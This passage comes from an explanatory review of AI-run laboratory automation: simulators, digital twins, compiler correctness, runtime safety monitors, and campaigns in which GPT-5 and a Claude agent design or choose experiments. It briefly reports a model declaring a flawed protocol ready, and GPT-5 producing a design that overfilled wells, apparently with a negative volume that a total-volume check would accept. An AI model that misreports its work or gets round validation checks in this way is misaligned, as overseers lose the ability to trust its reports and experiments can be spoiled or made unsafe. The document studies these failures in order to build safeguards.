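In another test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the reader at the same time, and asked it to check its work without a simulator. It found the conflict, then found a new one that its correction had created, and then declared the protocol ready. The protocol still inserted plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way. This was one older model on one task, and newer models may well do better. But a simulator's collision check doesn't depend on the model noticing its own mistake.

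As *AEGIS* points out, PRISM simulates the movement of the robots and plates but not how the tip draws up and dispenses liquid. VERID would catch an overfilled well that PRISM would miss. Neither simulates the physics that spoiled the first serial dilution.

*MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) simulates more physical processes, combining robot motion with particle-based liquids and powders, heat transfer and basic reaction kinetics. This could reveal a spill or an incomplete reaction that volume counts would miss. However, a more detailed simulation needs more information. For example, when MATTERIX reconstructs an object from video, the user still has to enter its mass and friction. A simulation that is realistic enough for pouring from a beaker may also be little help in predicting a film of dye inside a pipette tip.

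### How the record can drift

Even a perfect simulator gives wrong answers if it starts from the wrong state. The well volumes in VERID's snapshots are modelled, so they can be wrong if the robot dispenses more or less than the modelled amount. Suppose a robot takes 2 µL more than the twin records each time it draws from a reservoir. After 50 draws, the reservoir contains 100 µL less than the twin shows, and a transfer that passes the next virtual run may draw air on the real robot.

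*Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its twin shows the state that the software commanded, and a camera separately records the true position of the robot's carriage so that people can compare the two. In the design in *Self-Building Labs*, an agent uses colour and depth images to refine the twin itself and keeps updating it as new observations arrive. Such images can easily show a misplaced plate, but a small error in the volume of a clear liquid is much harder to see.

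### Resuming after a fault

In VERID's second case study, communication failed while the robot was diluting the fourth dye. The twin still had the record of the first three, so the agent resumed from the fault without losing the finished work.

The resumed part of a run is best treated as a new run with a new check, as are the steps that remain after a repair by hand, because liquid may have evaporated in the meantime or a person may have moved something. VERID requires every command block to pass a virtual run, so the resumed part gets this check when the agent submits it as a new block.

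The check still depends on knowing where the first run stopped. Suppose the connection fails while the robot is moving 100 µL of diluted dye from column 5 to column 6 of the plate. Column 6 already contains 100 µL of water. There are two ways for the twin to be wrong:

- **The transfer happened, but the twin has no record of it.** The resumed run repeats the transfer. The simulation predicts 200 µL in each well of column 6, but the real wells receive 300 µL and overflow.
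- **The transfer did not happen, but the twin recorded it.** The resumed run moves plain water from column 6 to column 7 and onwards. Column 5 keeps 100 µL too much, and column 6 ends up empty. From column 7 on, the volumes match the twin's record, but the wells contain no dye.

Both protocols would pass the virtual run. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of software agents, describes the general problem. Restoring a saved state does not change the outside world, so the resumed system can combine information from different moments. *BioAgent* (2026), a system that teaches robots laboratory skills, therefore uses the current state of the experiment to decide whether the robot can safely retry a step or whether the right conditions must be restored first.

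Software can also require a person to confirm the state of the laboratory. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, describe a flow-chemistry platform whose control software rejects requests that conflict with its record of the robot's state. An on-site technician must also certify that the vials are in the right places before chemistry can begin.

For the interrupted dilution, a photograph of column 6 would show whether the dye had arrived. With colourless liquids, the laboratory would need to measure something else, such as the weight of the plate or the height of the liquid. If it can't do that, discarding the uncertain row is probably better than relying on the twin.

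## Compiling and monitoring the run

The validator checks the formal protocol, but the machines carry out the much longer list of device commands that the compiler generates from it. If the compiler makes a mistake, the laboratory runs a different experiment from the one the validator checked.

### From specification to device commands

Experiment-as-Code, the stack that Yang and colleagues built at the University of Michigan, shows what happens in between. Suppose the task is to measure how well a salt solution conducts electricity, using a pump, a valve and a potentiostat (an instrument that applies a voltage and measures the current).

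1. A scientist or an agent writes a declarative specification, which lists operations and parameters but not how each device performs them. One line might be `pump_2.dispense: {flow_rate: 4, volume: 0.7}`.
2. The compiler checks the specification against the laboratory state, including parameter ranges, the order of dependent steps and the abilities of each device.
3. The compiler turns the specification into a graph of tasks. It adds steps that the author left out, such as connecting to each device and shutting it down afterwards. An arrow from pumping to measuring means that the measurement can't start until the pump has finished.
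4. A scheduler assigns times and devices. It can run independent tasks in parallel, and it groups tasks that need the same temperature.
5. The execution engine sends out the tasks and checks the live state before each one. It allows a command to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free, 80 °C is within its safe range, and its calibration covers that temperature.
6. A last layer translates each task into the manufacturer's commands. For one valve, `valve.set: {dest: 5}` becomes the text `G005` on a serial line. The devices' replies update the laboratory state.

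Yang and colleagues tried this on Clio, an existing robotic platform for testing battery electrolytes. Clio's old workflow always measured density and viscosity along with conductivity, and skipping a measurement meant changing the core code. With the new stack, a JSON file specified conductivity alone. The system measured the six lithium sulfate solutions at 298 K (25 °C). Conductivity was highest at 2.15 mol/kg, and the results were consistent with measurements published in 1988.

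This agreement is good evidence that the commands did what the specification described, for one experiment on one platform. Yang and colleagues also report savings in time and materials but give no figures. The stack is supposed to pause, abort or recover when a device fails, but they report no tests of this with deliberate faults. The researchers defined the experiment themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens when a language model writes the specification.

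### What a correct compiler preserves

Compiling always changes a protocol, so correctness has to mean that certain things survive the change. Let $B(p, s)$ be everything that protocol $p$ permits to happen from laboratory state $s$. Let $D(C(p), s)$ be everything the devices might do when they receive the compiled commands $C(p)$, and let $\alpha$ translate a record of device actions back into the protocol's terms. The compiler is correct if

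$$\alpha\big(D(C(p), s)\big) \subseteq B(p, s)$$

for every accepted protocol and every state in which the validator would accept it. The compiler may choose between two identical pumps, or reorder steps that don't affect each other. It must preserve the amounts, the identity of each container, the order of dependent steps, the completion conditions and the branches.

Timing often matters too, unlike in most ordinary software. If the scheduler leaves a plate waiting an extra 40 minutes between adding an enzyme and adding the solution that stops it, the enzyme works for too long, even though every step is in the right order.

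Units are another easy way to break a protocol. Yang and colleagues point out that some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), while others take the relative centrifugal force, in multiples of gravity (× g). For a rotor of radius $r$ centimetres spinning at $N$ rpm,

$$\text{force} = 1.118 \times 10^{-5} \, r N^2.$$

Suppose a protocol calls for spinning living cells at 300 × g in a rotor with a radius of 8 cm. The right speed is about 1,830 rpm. If the compiler passes 300 to a centrifuge that takes speeds in rpm, the force is only 8 × g, and most of the cells will probably stay in suspension. If the protocol calls for 15,000 × g, the same bug produces about 20,100 × g, which is a third too high. A range check could miss both errors, because a centrifuge may well be able to run at both 300 and 15,000 rpm.

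A correct conversion can become wrong if the scheduler later moves the cells to a different centrifuge. In a free centrifuge with a 16 cm rotor, for example, 1,830 rpm produces 600 × g. The compiler therefore has to keep the force in the task graph and convert it to rpm only after the scheduler chooses a machine. Li and colleagues' LabCompiler also leaves devices out of its graph until the last stage.

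Some instruments reply as soon as they receive a command, and others only when they have carried it out. If the software takes a pump's early reply to mean that pumping has finished, the potentiostat may measure an empty cell, even though the software sent the commands in the right order. The design by Zhang and colleagues avoids this by distinguishing "accepted" from "completed".

### Whether anyone has proved a compiler correct

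No laboratory compiler appears to have a published proof of correctness. Such proofs are possible for ordinary software, and the best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. Li and colleagues call LabCompiler's device code "validated", but this means that the code passed a set of checks.

Proving that a compiler translates protocols correctly would require a mathematical definition of what every protocol means. Abate and colleagues observed in 2017 that protocol languages often lack one, and designed their own language to include one. Their equations describe mixing, dispensing and waiting, but not the commands of a particular robot. In 2021, Cardelli and colleagues still called it "conceivable" that a compiler could tailor an abstract instruction to a known piece of equipment. The proof would also require an equally exact model of each device, including what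 it does after a communication timeout.

Checking each translation is easier than proving that the translator is always right. The checker for droplet chips described earlier compares the electrode commands with the intended operations. For the centrifuge, a few lines of code could convert the rpm back into a force for the chosen rotor and compare it with the force in the protocol.

Another option is to limit how much code can control the hardware. In *PUDA* (2026), a software harness for self-driving laboratories, agents build protocols from named commands, and only reviewed driver code operates the instruments. Agents can't rewrite that code during an experiment. A wrong unit in a driver would still affect every protocol that uses the driver, but people would only have to find and fix the error once.

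### The gap between check and use

A correctly compiled protocol can still fail if the laboratory changes after the check. Suppose a reservoir holds 12 mL of water when the validator accepts a serial dilution that needs 9.6 mL. While the run waits in a queue, another user's run takes 4 mL. Only 8 mL is left, so the last 16 wells get no water.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a sequence borrowed from databases. The software locks the equipment and materials that a request needs, records their current state, simulates the request, and tests the result against the safety limits. It sends commands to the machines only after this test, and it releases the locks after confirming that the outcome matches the target. Locking before the simulation prevents other programs from taking the materials between the simulation and the run.

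Locks restrict what software can do, but they don't stop water from evaporating or people from moving plates. *Safe-SDL* also calls for a rollback after a failure, which is routine in a database but impossible once two liquids have mixed.

Live checks before each task catch some of the remaining changes, but they can come late. If a check at step 900 of 1,000 shows that the reservoir is empty, most of the work and materials may already be wasted. A laboratory therefore needs a full check immediately before the run as well as smaller checks during it.

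Some changes don't show up in the recorded state. Yang and colleagues give the example of an incubator whose calibration has lapsed, so it reports the set temperature while the chamber is at a different one. Their stack therefore treats an out-of-date calibration as a reason to reject a step, even if every reading looks normal.

### A temperature rule and its margin

A runtime monitor compares readings with rules while the run is in progress. Signal temporal logic is a widely used language for writing such rules. It combines conditions on a signal with operators such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$), each with a time window. For example,

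$$\Box_{[0,20]}\,(T \le 65)$$

means that the temperature must stay at or below 65 °C for the first 20 minutes. Suppose a sensor in the flask gives these readings:

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature $T$ (°C) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 63 | 61 |
| $65 - T$ (°C) | 43 | 24 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The margin of an "always" rule, which logicians call its robustness, is the smallest value in the last row, here 2 °C. In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), a signal satisfies the rule if the margin is positive and breaks it if the margin is negative. For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the largest value instead. If the flask must reach 60 °C at some point and its highest temperature is 63 °C, the margin is 63 − 60 = 3 °C.

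During the run, the monitor has only part of the trace, so *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) calculates a range that contains every margin still possible. After 10 minutes, the margin of the "always" rule can't end up above 8 °C. If the flask can't get hotter than 100 °C, the margin also can't end up below −35 °C. *mstlo* (2026) describes monitoring software that can calculate such ranges or report a violation at the first reading that breaks an "always" rule, but it's certain that the rule has been met only when the 20 minutes are over.

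The margin applies only to the readings, which may miss the highest temperature. If the flask can warm or cool by up to 4 °C per minute, it could have reached 70 °C between the readings at minutes 10 and 15. With a reading every 10 seconds, the temperature could rise at most about 0.3 °C above the higher of two neighbouring readings. A monitor that requires a margin of 0.5 °C would then allow for rises between readings, but not for a sensor that reads 3 °C too low.

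Zhang and colleagues propose a gate that requires such a safety margin. It limits the temperature $T$ and the robot's contact force $F$, and requires a minimum distance $d$ between the robot and protected glassware. To compare degrees, newtons and millimetres, it divides each margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest:

$$m = \min\left\{ \frac{T_{\text{crit}} - T}{s_T},\; \frac{F_{\max} - F}{s_F},\; \frac{d - d_{\text{safe}}}{s_d} \right\}.$$

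Suppose the limits are 80 °C, 5 N and 20 mm, and the scales are 10 °C, 5 N and 10 mm. Readings of 74 °C, 4 N and 30 mm then give margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, so $m = 0.2$. If the gate requires at least 0.25, it blocks the waiting commands and starts a safe response that people configured beforehand. With a force scale of 2 N, the smallest margin would be 0.5 and the run would continue, so choosing the scales is a safety decision.

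The gate also acts if a reading is out of date or a component stops sending its regular "still working" signal. It runs independently of the model, including during long waits. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated the gate on hardware, so nobody knows how often it would miss a hazard or interrupt a good run. They designed it for experiments that a model controls live, but it could also monitor a run of a fixed protocol.

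### Monitors made from written rules

Most laboratories already have many of the rules a monitor needs in safety manuals and on chemical data sheets. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into monitors. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. Its translation lists the two substances, the actions to watch (pouring, transferring and mixing), the forbidden condition, the severity and the response, which is to block the action.

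Ordinary software then selects the matching check from a library and fills in the details. During the run, the monitor can let an action pass, modify it or block it, without calling a language model.

The translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of rules from source types absent from the training data. It was better at identifying which actions a rule applies to, with an $F_1$ of 0.79. In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of episodes with the translator's monitors and 39.5% with monitors from the same language model before training, so the 39.5% is not the rate for a laboratory without monitors. The safety layer logged these events itself, so the counts may omit hazards that no monitor covered.

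A scripted test with 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios is more informative. The monitors caught 41 of the unsafe ones. Perfect translations of the rules would have caught 54, and the other 16 needed kinds of monitor that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat from a reaction. Better translation could therefore fix 13 of the 29 misses. The monitors raised seven false alarms in the safe scenarios, and even perfect translations raised four. All the tests ran in simulation, without the noisy sensors of a real laboratory.

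### Watching the pipette

The Opentrons OT-2, a popular low-cost pipetting robot, can't sense whether a tip has drawn up any liquid. The camera layer of *AEGIS* tries to make up for this with a webcam. It photographs the tip four times for each well: after drawing up liquid, on the way to the well, while dispensing, and afterwards. A statistical model trained on normal wells scores how unusual the images look. Wells that score outside the normal range for that run go to a vision-language model, which alone decides whether to pause.

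In an offline test, the statistical model had an average precision of 0.89, which measures how well its scores rank failed wells above normal ones. A random ranking would get about 0.58. The model did much worse at the threshold actually used, which was set from a single normal well on each plate. It flagged 23 of 36 failed wells (64%) but also 6 of 10 normal ones (60%), for an $F_1$ of 0.71. Flagging every well would have scored 0.88. The scores contain useful information, but this threshold hardly separated failed wells from normal ones.

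The live tests included the vision-language model, with five runs for each condition. The system caught all five missing tips. When the robot dispensed only part of a red or yellow dye, the system caught three of five failures with each colour, or all five if every well went to the vision-language model. With clear water, which is almost invisible from the side in a clear tip, it caught none of five, or one of five if every well went to the model.

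The robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a failed dispense. Collecting the images took 4 seconds and running the vision-language model took 5.5, and the robot then continued to the next point where the protocol allowed a pause. This is fast enough to protect the rest of the plate if every well gets a fresh tip. If wells share a tip, the next well may be contaminated before the robot stops. The camera is too slow to prevent collisions, since an arm moving at 10 cm per second travels more than a metre in 13 seconds.

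More expensive pipetting robots measure the pressure in each channel, which doesn't depend on the colour of the liquid. *AEGIS* puts their price at $100,000 to $300,000. For clear liquids, it suggests photographing the plate from above after the run, which would identify bad wells but not prevent them.

### When stopping is unsafe

A monitor can sometimes correct a command instead of stopping the run. *Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function, a rule that restricts commands more tightly as the system approaches a limit. For a flask with a limit of 65 °C, the rule could be

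$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(65 - T).$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.2 per minute, the flask may warm at up to 1 °C per minute at 60 °C and 0.2 °C per minute at 64 °C. If the protocol specifies 3 °C per minute at 60 °C, the software reduces the rate to 1 °C per minute. But if a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no available command satisfies the rule.

Switching everything off can then make the situation worse. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that if a reactor loses its cooling, the unreacted material keeps reacting and heats the vessel in proportion to how much is left. Suppose the complete reaction would warm the uncooled mixture by 80 °C. If a quarter of the material is unreacted when the cooling stops at 60 °C, the temperature rises by 20 °C, which may be enough to start a second reaction that releases more heat.

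Stopping the stirrer can be dangerous even when no reaction is planned. *What if your agitator fails*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists boiling near heated surfaces, freezing near cooled ones and solids settling out among the possible effects. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that a powder drier can stay hot long after shutdown, so that residues inside begin to decompose.

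When a reaction gives off heat, a safe response is usually to stop adding the reagent but continue stirring and cooling. Adding the reagent slowly helps because little unreacted material builds up. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, the system used a temperature sensor to control the slow addition of hydrogen peroxide during an oxidation.

The right response also depends on which safety functions the device already has. Yang and colleagues note that many centrifuges can't spin with the lid open, even if the script includes a spin command. Other devices only raise an alarm and leave the decision to stop to the laboratory's software.

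A robot that stops safely may still need help to continue. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people operate a robotic arm remotely to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing holder and pick up a fallen vial. People tended to finish faster when the controls for tilting the gripper were separate from those for moving it, although the study was small. After a remote repair, as after any repair by hand, the remaining steps need a new check.

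### Why a monitor doesn't change the plan

A monitor that slows a heater or stops a pump changes what the machines do, but the plan stays fixed if people set the monitor's rules before the run. If $m$ is the monitor, command $k$ becomes

$$u_k = m\big(p_t(o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}),\; o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}\big).$$

The protocol and the monitor together are simply a larger program that branches on readings, as long as the monitor never calls the proposer.

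The validator then has to check the protocol and the monitor together, including every place where the run might stop. The serial dilution has about 1,000 steps, and stopping at some of them would leave a full tip hanging over the plate. If the monitor always lets the robot finish its current transfer and drop the tip, the validator has only 192 stopping points to check, one after each transfer.

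## How the model adapts between runs

When a run ends, the plan and everything around it can change again. A laboratory has to decide which changes the language model may make by itself and which need a person. The table lists six things that can change, using the serial dilution as an example.

| What can change | Example for the next dilution run |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters | Dilute three-fold instead of two-fold |
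| The protocol | Mix each column four times after every transfer |
| The permitted materials | Add a fifth dye to the list |
| The model's tools | Let the model run its own data analysis or search the web |
| The objective | Use as little dye as possible, instead of finding the widest linear range |
| The campaign limits | Allow 20 plates instead of 10 |

*Campaign limits* are bounds that people approve in advance on what the model may request during a campaign, such as the methods, the samples and the number of measurements. Some limits apply to each protocol separately, like a list of approved methods. Others apply to the campaign as a whole. If run $i$ takes $n_i$ measurements and people have approved $N$ in total, run $t$ may start only if

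$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i \le N.$$

To check this, a validator needs both the new protocol and a count of the earlier measurements, stored where the model can't edit it.

Two 2026 campaigns differed in who held these powers. During the first, people changed nearly everything in the table. In the second, a researcher approved explicit limits at the start and raised one of them 20 minutes later.

### GPT-5's recipes for making protein

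Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. The reaction mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, amino acids and energy sources. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues reported a campaign in which GPT-5 designed such mixtures and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston tested them. The protein in this campaign glows green, so a plate reader can easily measure how much each well has made.

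The objective was a low cost per gram:

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre of reaction mixture}}{\text{titre}},$$

where the titre is the number of grams of protein per litre. A recipe can therefore improve by becoming cheaper, by making more protein, or both.

GPT-5 described each plate in a file that had to satisfy a schema with three parts. The first covers the whole plate, including its size, the columns reserved for standards, and the number and position of controls. The second covers each sample and checks that it has the right number of replicates. The third lists each sample's reagents and volumes and checks them against the stock list and the permitted amounts.

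GPT-5 filled 312 of a plate's 384 wells with 78 mixtures in four copies each. Another 48 were reserved for standards, which contain known amounts of the green protein and let the software convert brightness into grams per litre. That leaves 24 wells for controls.

Each well holds 20 µL, but GPT-5 controlled only about half of that volume. Lysate takes up 5 µL, DNA 2 µL and a basic buffer 2 µL, which leaves 11 µL. Ginkgo Bioworks' code repository, *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes a sample recipe with 16 reagents, from 100 nL (nanolitres) of spermidine to 2,900 nL of potassium glutamate. The last ingredient, 600 nL of water, brings the total to 11,000 nL (11 µL).

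Some designs failed the schema, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Software then turned each accepted design file into a run of a workflow that Ginkgo's staff had written. In each run, machines dispense the buffer, GPT-5's reagents, the DNA and then the lysate. A first reading confirms that the standards and lysate are in place. The plate then incubates at 30 °C, normally for 20 hours, before the final reading.

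GPT-5 could have written these workflows too, but Smith and colleagues wanted it to explore the biology instead of debugging laboratory software. In the table's terms, GPT-5 changed parameters, and Ginkgo was responsible for the protocol.

### Two plates that passed the schema

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of GPT-5's 480 plates after the machines had run them. One flaw came from GPT-5's code, which divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. As a result, every well contained only glucose and ribose from the reagent list, and the reactions made no protein.

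In the other, GPT-5 tried to fit more reagents into the well than it could hold. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, it did this by giving water a negative volume, but Smith and colleagues describe an attempt to override the 2 µL of basic buffer. Both accounts end with an overfull reaction, so they probably describe the same incident.

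A negative volume could get past a check on the total. For example, a recipe with 12,000 nL of reagents and −1,000 nL of water adds up to the permitted 11,000 nL, but the well receives 12,000 nL because the machine can't dispense a negative volume. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway at the larger volume. Ginkgo then changed the schema to reject such designs.

Two flawed plates out of 480 is a low rate (0.4%), but it includes only the flaws that people noticed. A unit error in one of 16 reagents might just look like a poor recipe.

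### Six rounds

Each plate was a separate run, but GPT-5 designed the plates in six large rounds, numbered from 0. The campaign took six months, and the last three rounds took two months. The table shows the size of each round and what people changed during or just before it.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | Changes made by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several stock solutions |
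| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | None listed |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Added reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better lysate, more reagents, internet access, a computer, data analysis software, the paper with the best previous recipe, more detailed data, and no more scoring of designs |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | None listed |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs by scoring GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric |

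The plates add up to 480. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures, slightly more than the 28,008 in the table. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives larger totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues also use these larger totals in their discussion, without explaining the difference.

Both pairs of numbers work out to about 62 different mixtures per plate, so the larger totals probably include about 100 extra plates of the same kind rather than reflect a different way of counting mixtures. The counts for each round cover plates whose data went back to GPT-5, so the extra plates may be ones whose data did not. The smaller totals better measure what GPT-5 had to learn from.

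The bandit results suggest that six rounds can be plenty for a good statistical method, but also that the first round should be small. Here the first round used 30% of the plates, and GPT-5 designed the mixtures from general knowledge alone. Much of that round went into getting the equipment to work reliably. GPT-5's notebook entries reported that titres from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%.

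Until round 3, GPT-5 received only the titres. It then also received the raw readings, liquid-handling errors, reagent batch numbers and actual incubation times. The incubation times matter because plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Without the times, GPT-5 could have mistaken the effect of a longer incubation for that of a better recipe.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

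The best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. The titre rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

The largest improvement came in round 3, when people changed at least seven things at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the new DNA template and lysate make it hard to tell what caused the gain. Better lysate can raise the titre of every recipe, even a bad one. The 78 best mixtures from round 2 would fit on one plate, and rerunning them with the new DNA and lysate would show how much of the gain came from those ingredients.

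Round 4 is better evidence for GPT-5's contribution. Smith and colleagues list no major change between rounds 3 and 4, yet costs fell and titres rose again. Chance could explain part of this improvement, because round 4 had about a third more mixtures than round 3 and so was more likely to include an unusually good one.

GPT-5 also suggested potassium phosphate, ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA before it saw the previous best recipe, and all of these turned out to be important in that recipe. It proposed more than 20 new reagents in total, and several appear in the best mixtures. People asked GPT-5 to rank its suggestions and then bought the ones they could get. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't commercially available.

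The new mixture costs about $1,283 per litre ($422 per gram of protein at 3.04 grams per litre), which is $393 less than the previous best mixture at $1,676. The reagents, which GPT-5 chose, account for only $64 of this saving. Their cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $143 to $79 per litre. The remaining $329, or 84% of the saving, must come from lysate and DNA.

The new recipe uses 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nM of DNA instead of 8.7 nM (nanomoles per litre). These are the standard amounts in Ginkgo's workflow, so people probably chose them. GPT-5's reagents may have helped the mixture make more protein from less lysate, but they aren't the main reason it is cheaper.

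The comparison is also between results from different laboratories. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) reported the 2.39 grams per litre in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, using their own lysate. They found their recipe by testing 1,231 mixtures, while GPT-5 had about 24 times as many attempts. They chose the mixtures with statistical designs, a machine learning tool and their own expertise.

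Michael Jewett, who leads the laboratory behind the earlier recipe, asked whether scientists or AI agents would do better if both had robots. Zhang Yaqi (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that his question led Ginkgo to plan a contest between scientists and OpenAI's agents, with the same robots testing both sides' recipes. The contest was due to run from mid-October to the end of 2026.

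The campaign used 384-well plates to search for good recipes, but the main reported figures come from small tubes that people prepared by hand. Tubes let in more oxygen and usually give more protein. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates, hardly better than the estimated 0.25 for Olsen and colleagues' recipe. Another of GPT-5's recipes made 0.72 grams per litre in plates and cost only slightly more per gram in tubes ($430). This second recipe is probably more useful for a laboratory that works with plates.

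### What the model concluded from its data

GPT-5 also drew general conclusions from the campaign, for example that adding spermidine, a cheap ingredient, increases the titre. In round 5, the median titre was 0.253 grams per litre for mixtures with spermidine and 0.131 for mixtures without it.

However, GPT-5 decided which mixtures got spermidine. If it mostly added spermidine to recipes that already looked promising, those recipes would have done better anyway. A fair test would compare identical recipes with and without spermidine. Olsen and colleagues found that adding spermidine alone to a very simple mixture did not help, although it could still help in combination with other ingredients. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's lessons as plausible but say they need further experiments.

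The recipes may also be specific to the green protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one on 12 other proteins, a common laboratory test detected six and a second method detected nine.

The campaign also tested ways of choosing between designs. In rounds 0 to 2, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each design. Rounds 3 and 4 dropped the scoring and picked at random among the designs that passed the schema. Costs kept falling, and the best recipes had included both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so there was no clear evidence that the scores helped.

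### A campaign with approved limits

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto gave an agent much less to change. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had to find the best way to oxidise a simpler chemical into an orange dye component. It proposed testing six oxidants at four amounts each. Chemists reviewed the proposal and prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand on one plate.

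From then on, the agent mainly decided which well to measure next. The instrument uses liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the substances in a sample and measures their masses. Each measurement, or injection, uses a little of the sample in one well, takes several minutes, and counts as one run here.

The agent drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's instructions. A card on the screen then showed the objective, the wells the agent could measure, the method and the maximum number of injections, and the researcher could approve or reject the whole card. After approval, the agent didn't need permission for each injection. At any time, the researcher could use a separate switch to turn off the agent's ability to act.

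Every request to measure a well goes through four checks:

1. Software on the laboratory server checks that the request is complete, the emergency stop is off, the agent has permission to act, and the request fits the campaign limits and the approved method.
2. The record system checks that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access. It then creates a record of the measurement.
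3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument and checks the method again, along with the length of the queue and the state of the instrument.
4. The software checks the instrument's status immediately after submission, to find out whether the measurement failed to start.

When a measurement finishes, an ordinary background program copies the data to the agent's workspace and wakes the agent. The agent analyses the result, records it and chooses the next well. It reads the campaign's saved records each time, so it can continue after the software restarts.

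### Twelve refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls during the physical campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the software stopped them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
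| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

The checks refused 10 of the agent's attempts to measure a well and let 31 injections through, so they stopped about a quarter of its attempts to use the instrument. Refusals made up less than 3% of all tool calls (12 of 465) because most calls don't operate the instrument.

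Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent usually responded sensibly. For example, when the researcher hadn't enabled the agent, it posted its request for the researcher to review. All 12 refusals happened in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

Most of the refusals prevented duplicate work or conflicts over the instrument. The agent never requested an unapproved method or too many injections, so the limits on these never had to stop it on the real instrument.

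Liu and colleagues didn't use the emergency stop either. It blocks new measurements and stops the background program from waking the agent, but lets a running injection finish.

The checks also don't assess chemical hazards. They control access to the instrument, so they would treat a well with a dangerous mixture like any other registered sample. In this campaign, the chemists reviewed the chemistry, and the agent could only measure reactions that people had already prepared. The gap would matter much more if the agent could order new reactions, which Liu and colleagues plan to allow next. They suggest adding a separate chemical safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

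### How well the agent chose its measurements

The agent found that potassium permanganate made far more of the product than any other oxidant, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product. It also noticed two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed. Some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made little product, so an agent that measured only the remaining starting material would have chosen badly.

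The physical campaign can't show how well the agent chose wells, since the researcher asked it to measure all 28. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the campaign with a simulated instrument, which returned the stored data for a well only when the agent selected it. They ran 23 replays with limits between 1 and 28 injections:

| Injection limit | Replays that found the best well | Chance that random selection includes it |
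| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 | 29% with 8 injections |

The agent typically first measured the best well at about its seventh injection. A random order would reach that well at injection $(28 + 1)/2 = 14.5$ on average. At 15 minutes per injection, the agent's order saves nearly two hours.

Random order is a weak comparison, however. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment, or with simpler rules. The published results for the plate make it possible to work out how one simple rule would do. Suppose a program measures all six oxidants at one randomly chosen amount, and then measures the winner at the other three amounts. Potassium permanganate wins at every amount. The best well contains the highest amount,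 so if the program starts there, it finds the well after 3.5 injections on average. If it starts with any other amount, it finds the well at the seventh, eighth or ninth injection. The overall average is

$$\frac{3.5 + 8 + 8 + 8}{4} \approx 6.9,$$

not counting repeats of failed measurements. This is about the same as the agent.

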